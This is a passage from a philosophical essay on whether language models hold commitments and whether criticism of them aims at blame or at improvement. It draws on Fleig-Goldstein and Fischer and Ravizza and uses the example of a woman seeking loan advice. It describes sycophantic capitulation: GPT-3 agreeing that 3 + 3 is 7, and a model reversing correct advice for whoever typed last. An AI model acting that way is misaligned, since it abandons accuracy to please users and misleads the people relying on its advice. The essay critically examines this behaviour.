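Fleig-Goldstein finds that language models already have weak commitments. GPT-3 often agreed and apologised when told that 3 + 3 is 7, whereas GPT-4 stuck to 6. This is a poor test by itself, because a model that never accepted correction would also stick to 6.

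The more serious objection is that something can be persistent without accepting a norm. Fleig-Goldstein agrees that a smart toaster would have a weak and limited commitment to toasting if it fetched bread when it had none and ordered more when the bread box was empty. But we criticise people for breaking their commitments partly because we think they accept that they ought to keep them. The toaster doesn't seem to accept anything, and it isn't clear that making it more persistent would change that.

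### What the criticism is for

How much of this matters depends on what a critic is trying to do. The woman with the loan might tell the model it ought to be ashamed of its advice and mean that it deserves blame, or she might just want better advice.

An agent deserves blame for something it has already done. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, this requires full guidance control, including ownership, as well as the knowledge condition. A model that revised excellently but had no view of itself would therefore not deserve blame for a bad revision. Even meeting these conditions may not be enough. Fischer and Ravizza hold Fred responsible for missing the wedding but don't blame him, and Vincent would also ask how often the mechanism had actually responded to reasons.

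An agent doesn't have to deserve criticism that is meant to improve its future conduct. Phil can face sanctions and incentives even though he isn't responsible. Fleig-Goldstein similarly thinks that an owner who scolds a dog should regard the scolding as training and not resent the dog. If an AI system lacked the commitments its job required, people could withdraw its privileges or confine it, but they would be excluding it because it was incompetent, not because it deserved to be excluded.

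Offering a model an argument requires more of it than scolding requires of a dog, because the critic relies on the model to weigh the argument's content. But it may require only that the model revise in response to reasons. The model could do this without being conscious, and even if everything about it came from its designers. It could also fail to respond to reasons involving promises, as long as the criticism concerned something else, such as harm.

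The woman needs the improvement to last only until the end of her conversation. If she wants the model to give the next person better advice, she has to reach the developer, who can retrain it. She is then partly criticizing people, who may deserve blame in the full sense. Keshet holds that responsibility for these systems remains with the people who design, deploy and use them.

A model that yields to anyone contributes nothing itself to any improvement in its answers, though it might look like an ideal pupil because it accepts every good correction. If most of its critics are right and supply the correct answer, its answers will become more accurate, but the gain is just the number of right critics minus the number of wrong ones.

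The improvement would not last either. Suppose the woman truthfully reports that her brother forgave the debt, and the model withdraws its advice. Her cousin then borrows the phone and types, "No, she still has to pay him." The model changes its answer back, even though her report is still in the conversation. It defers to whoever typed last, whereas Gudmunsen's machine at least deferred to a fixed record of human decisions. The model therefore fails even the weaker standard for criticism that aims to improve conduct. Explaining why the advice was wrong gained the woman nothing over telling the model what to say.
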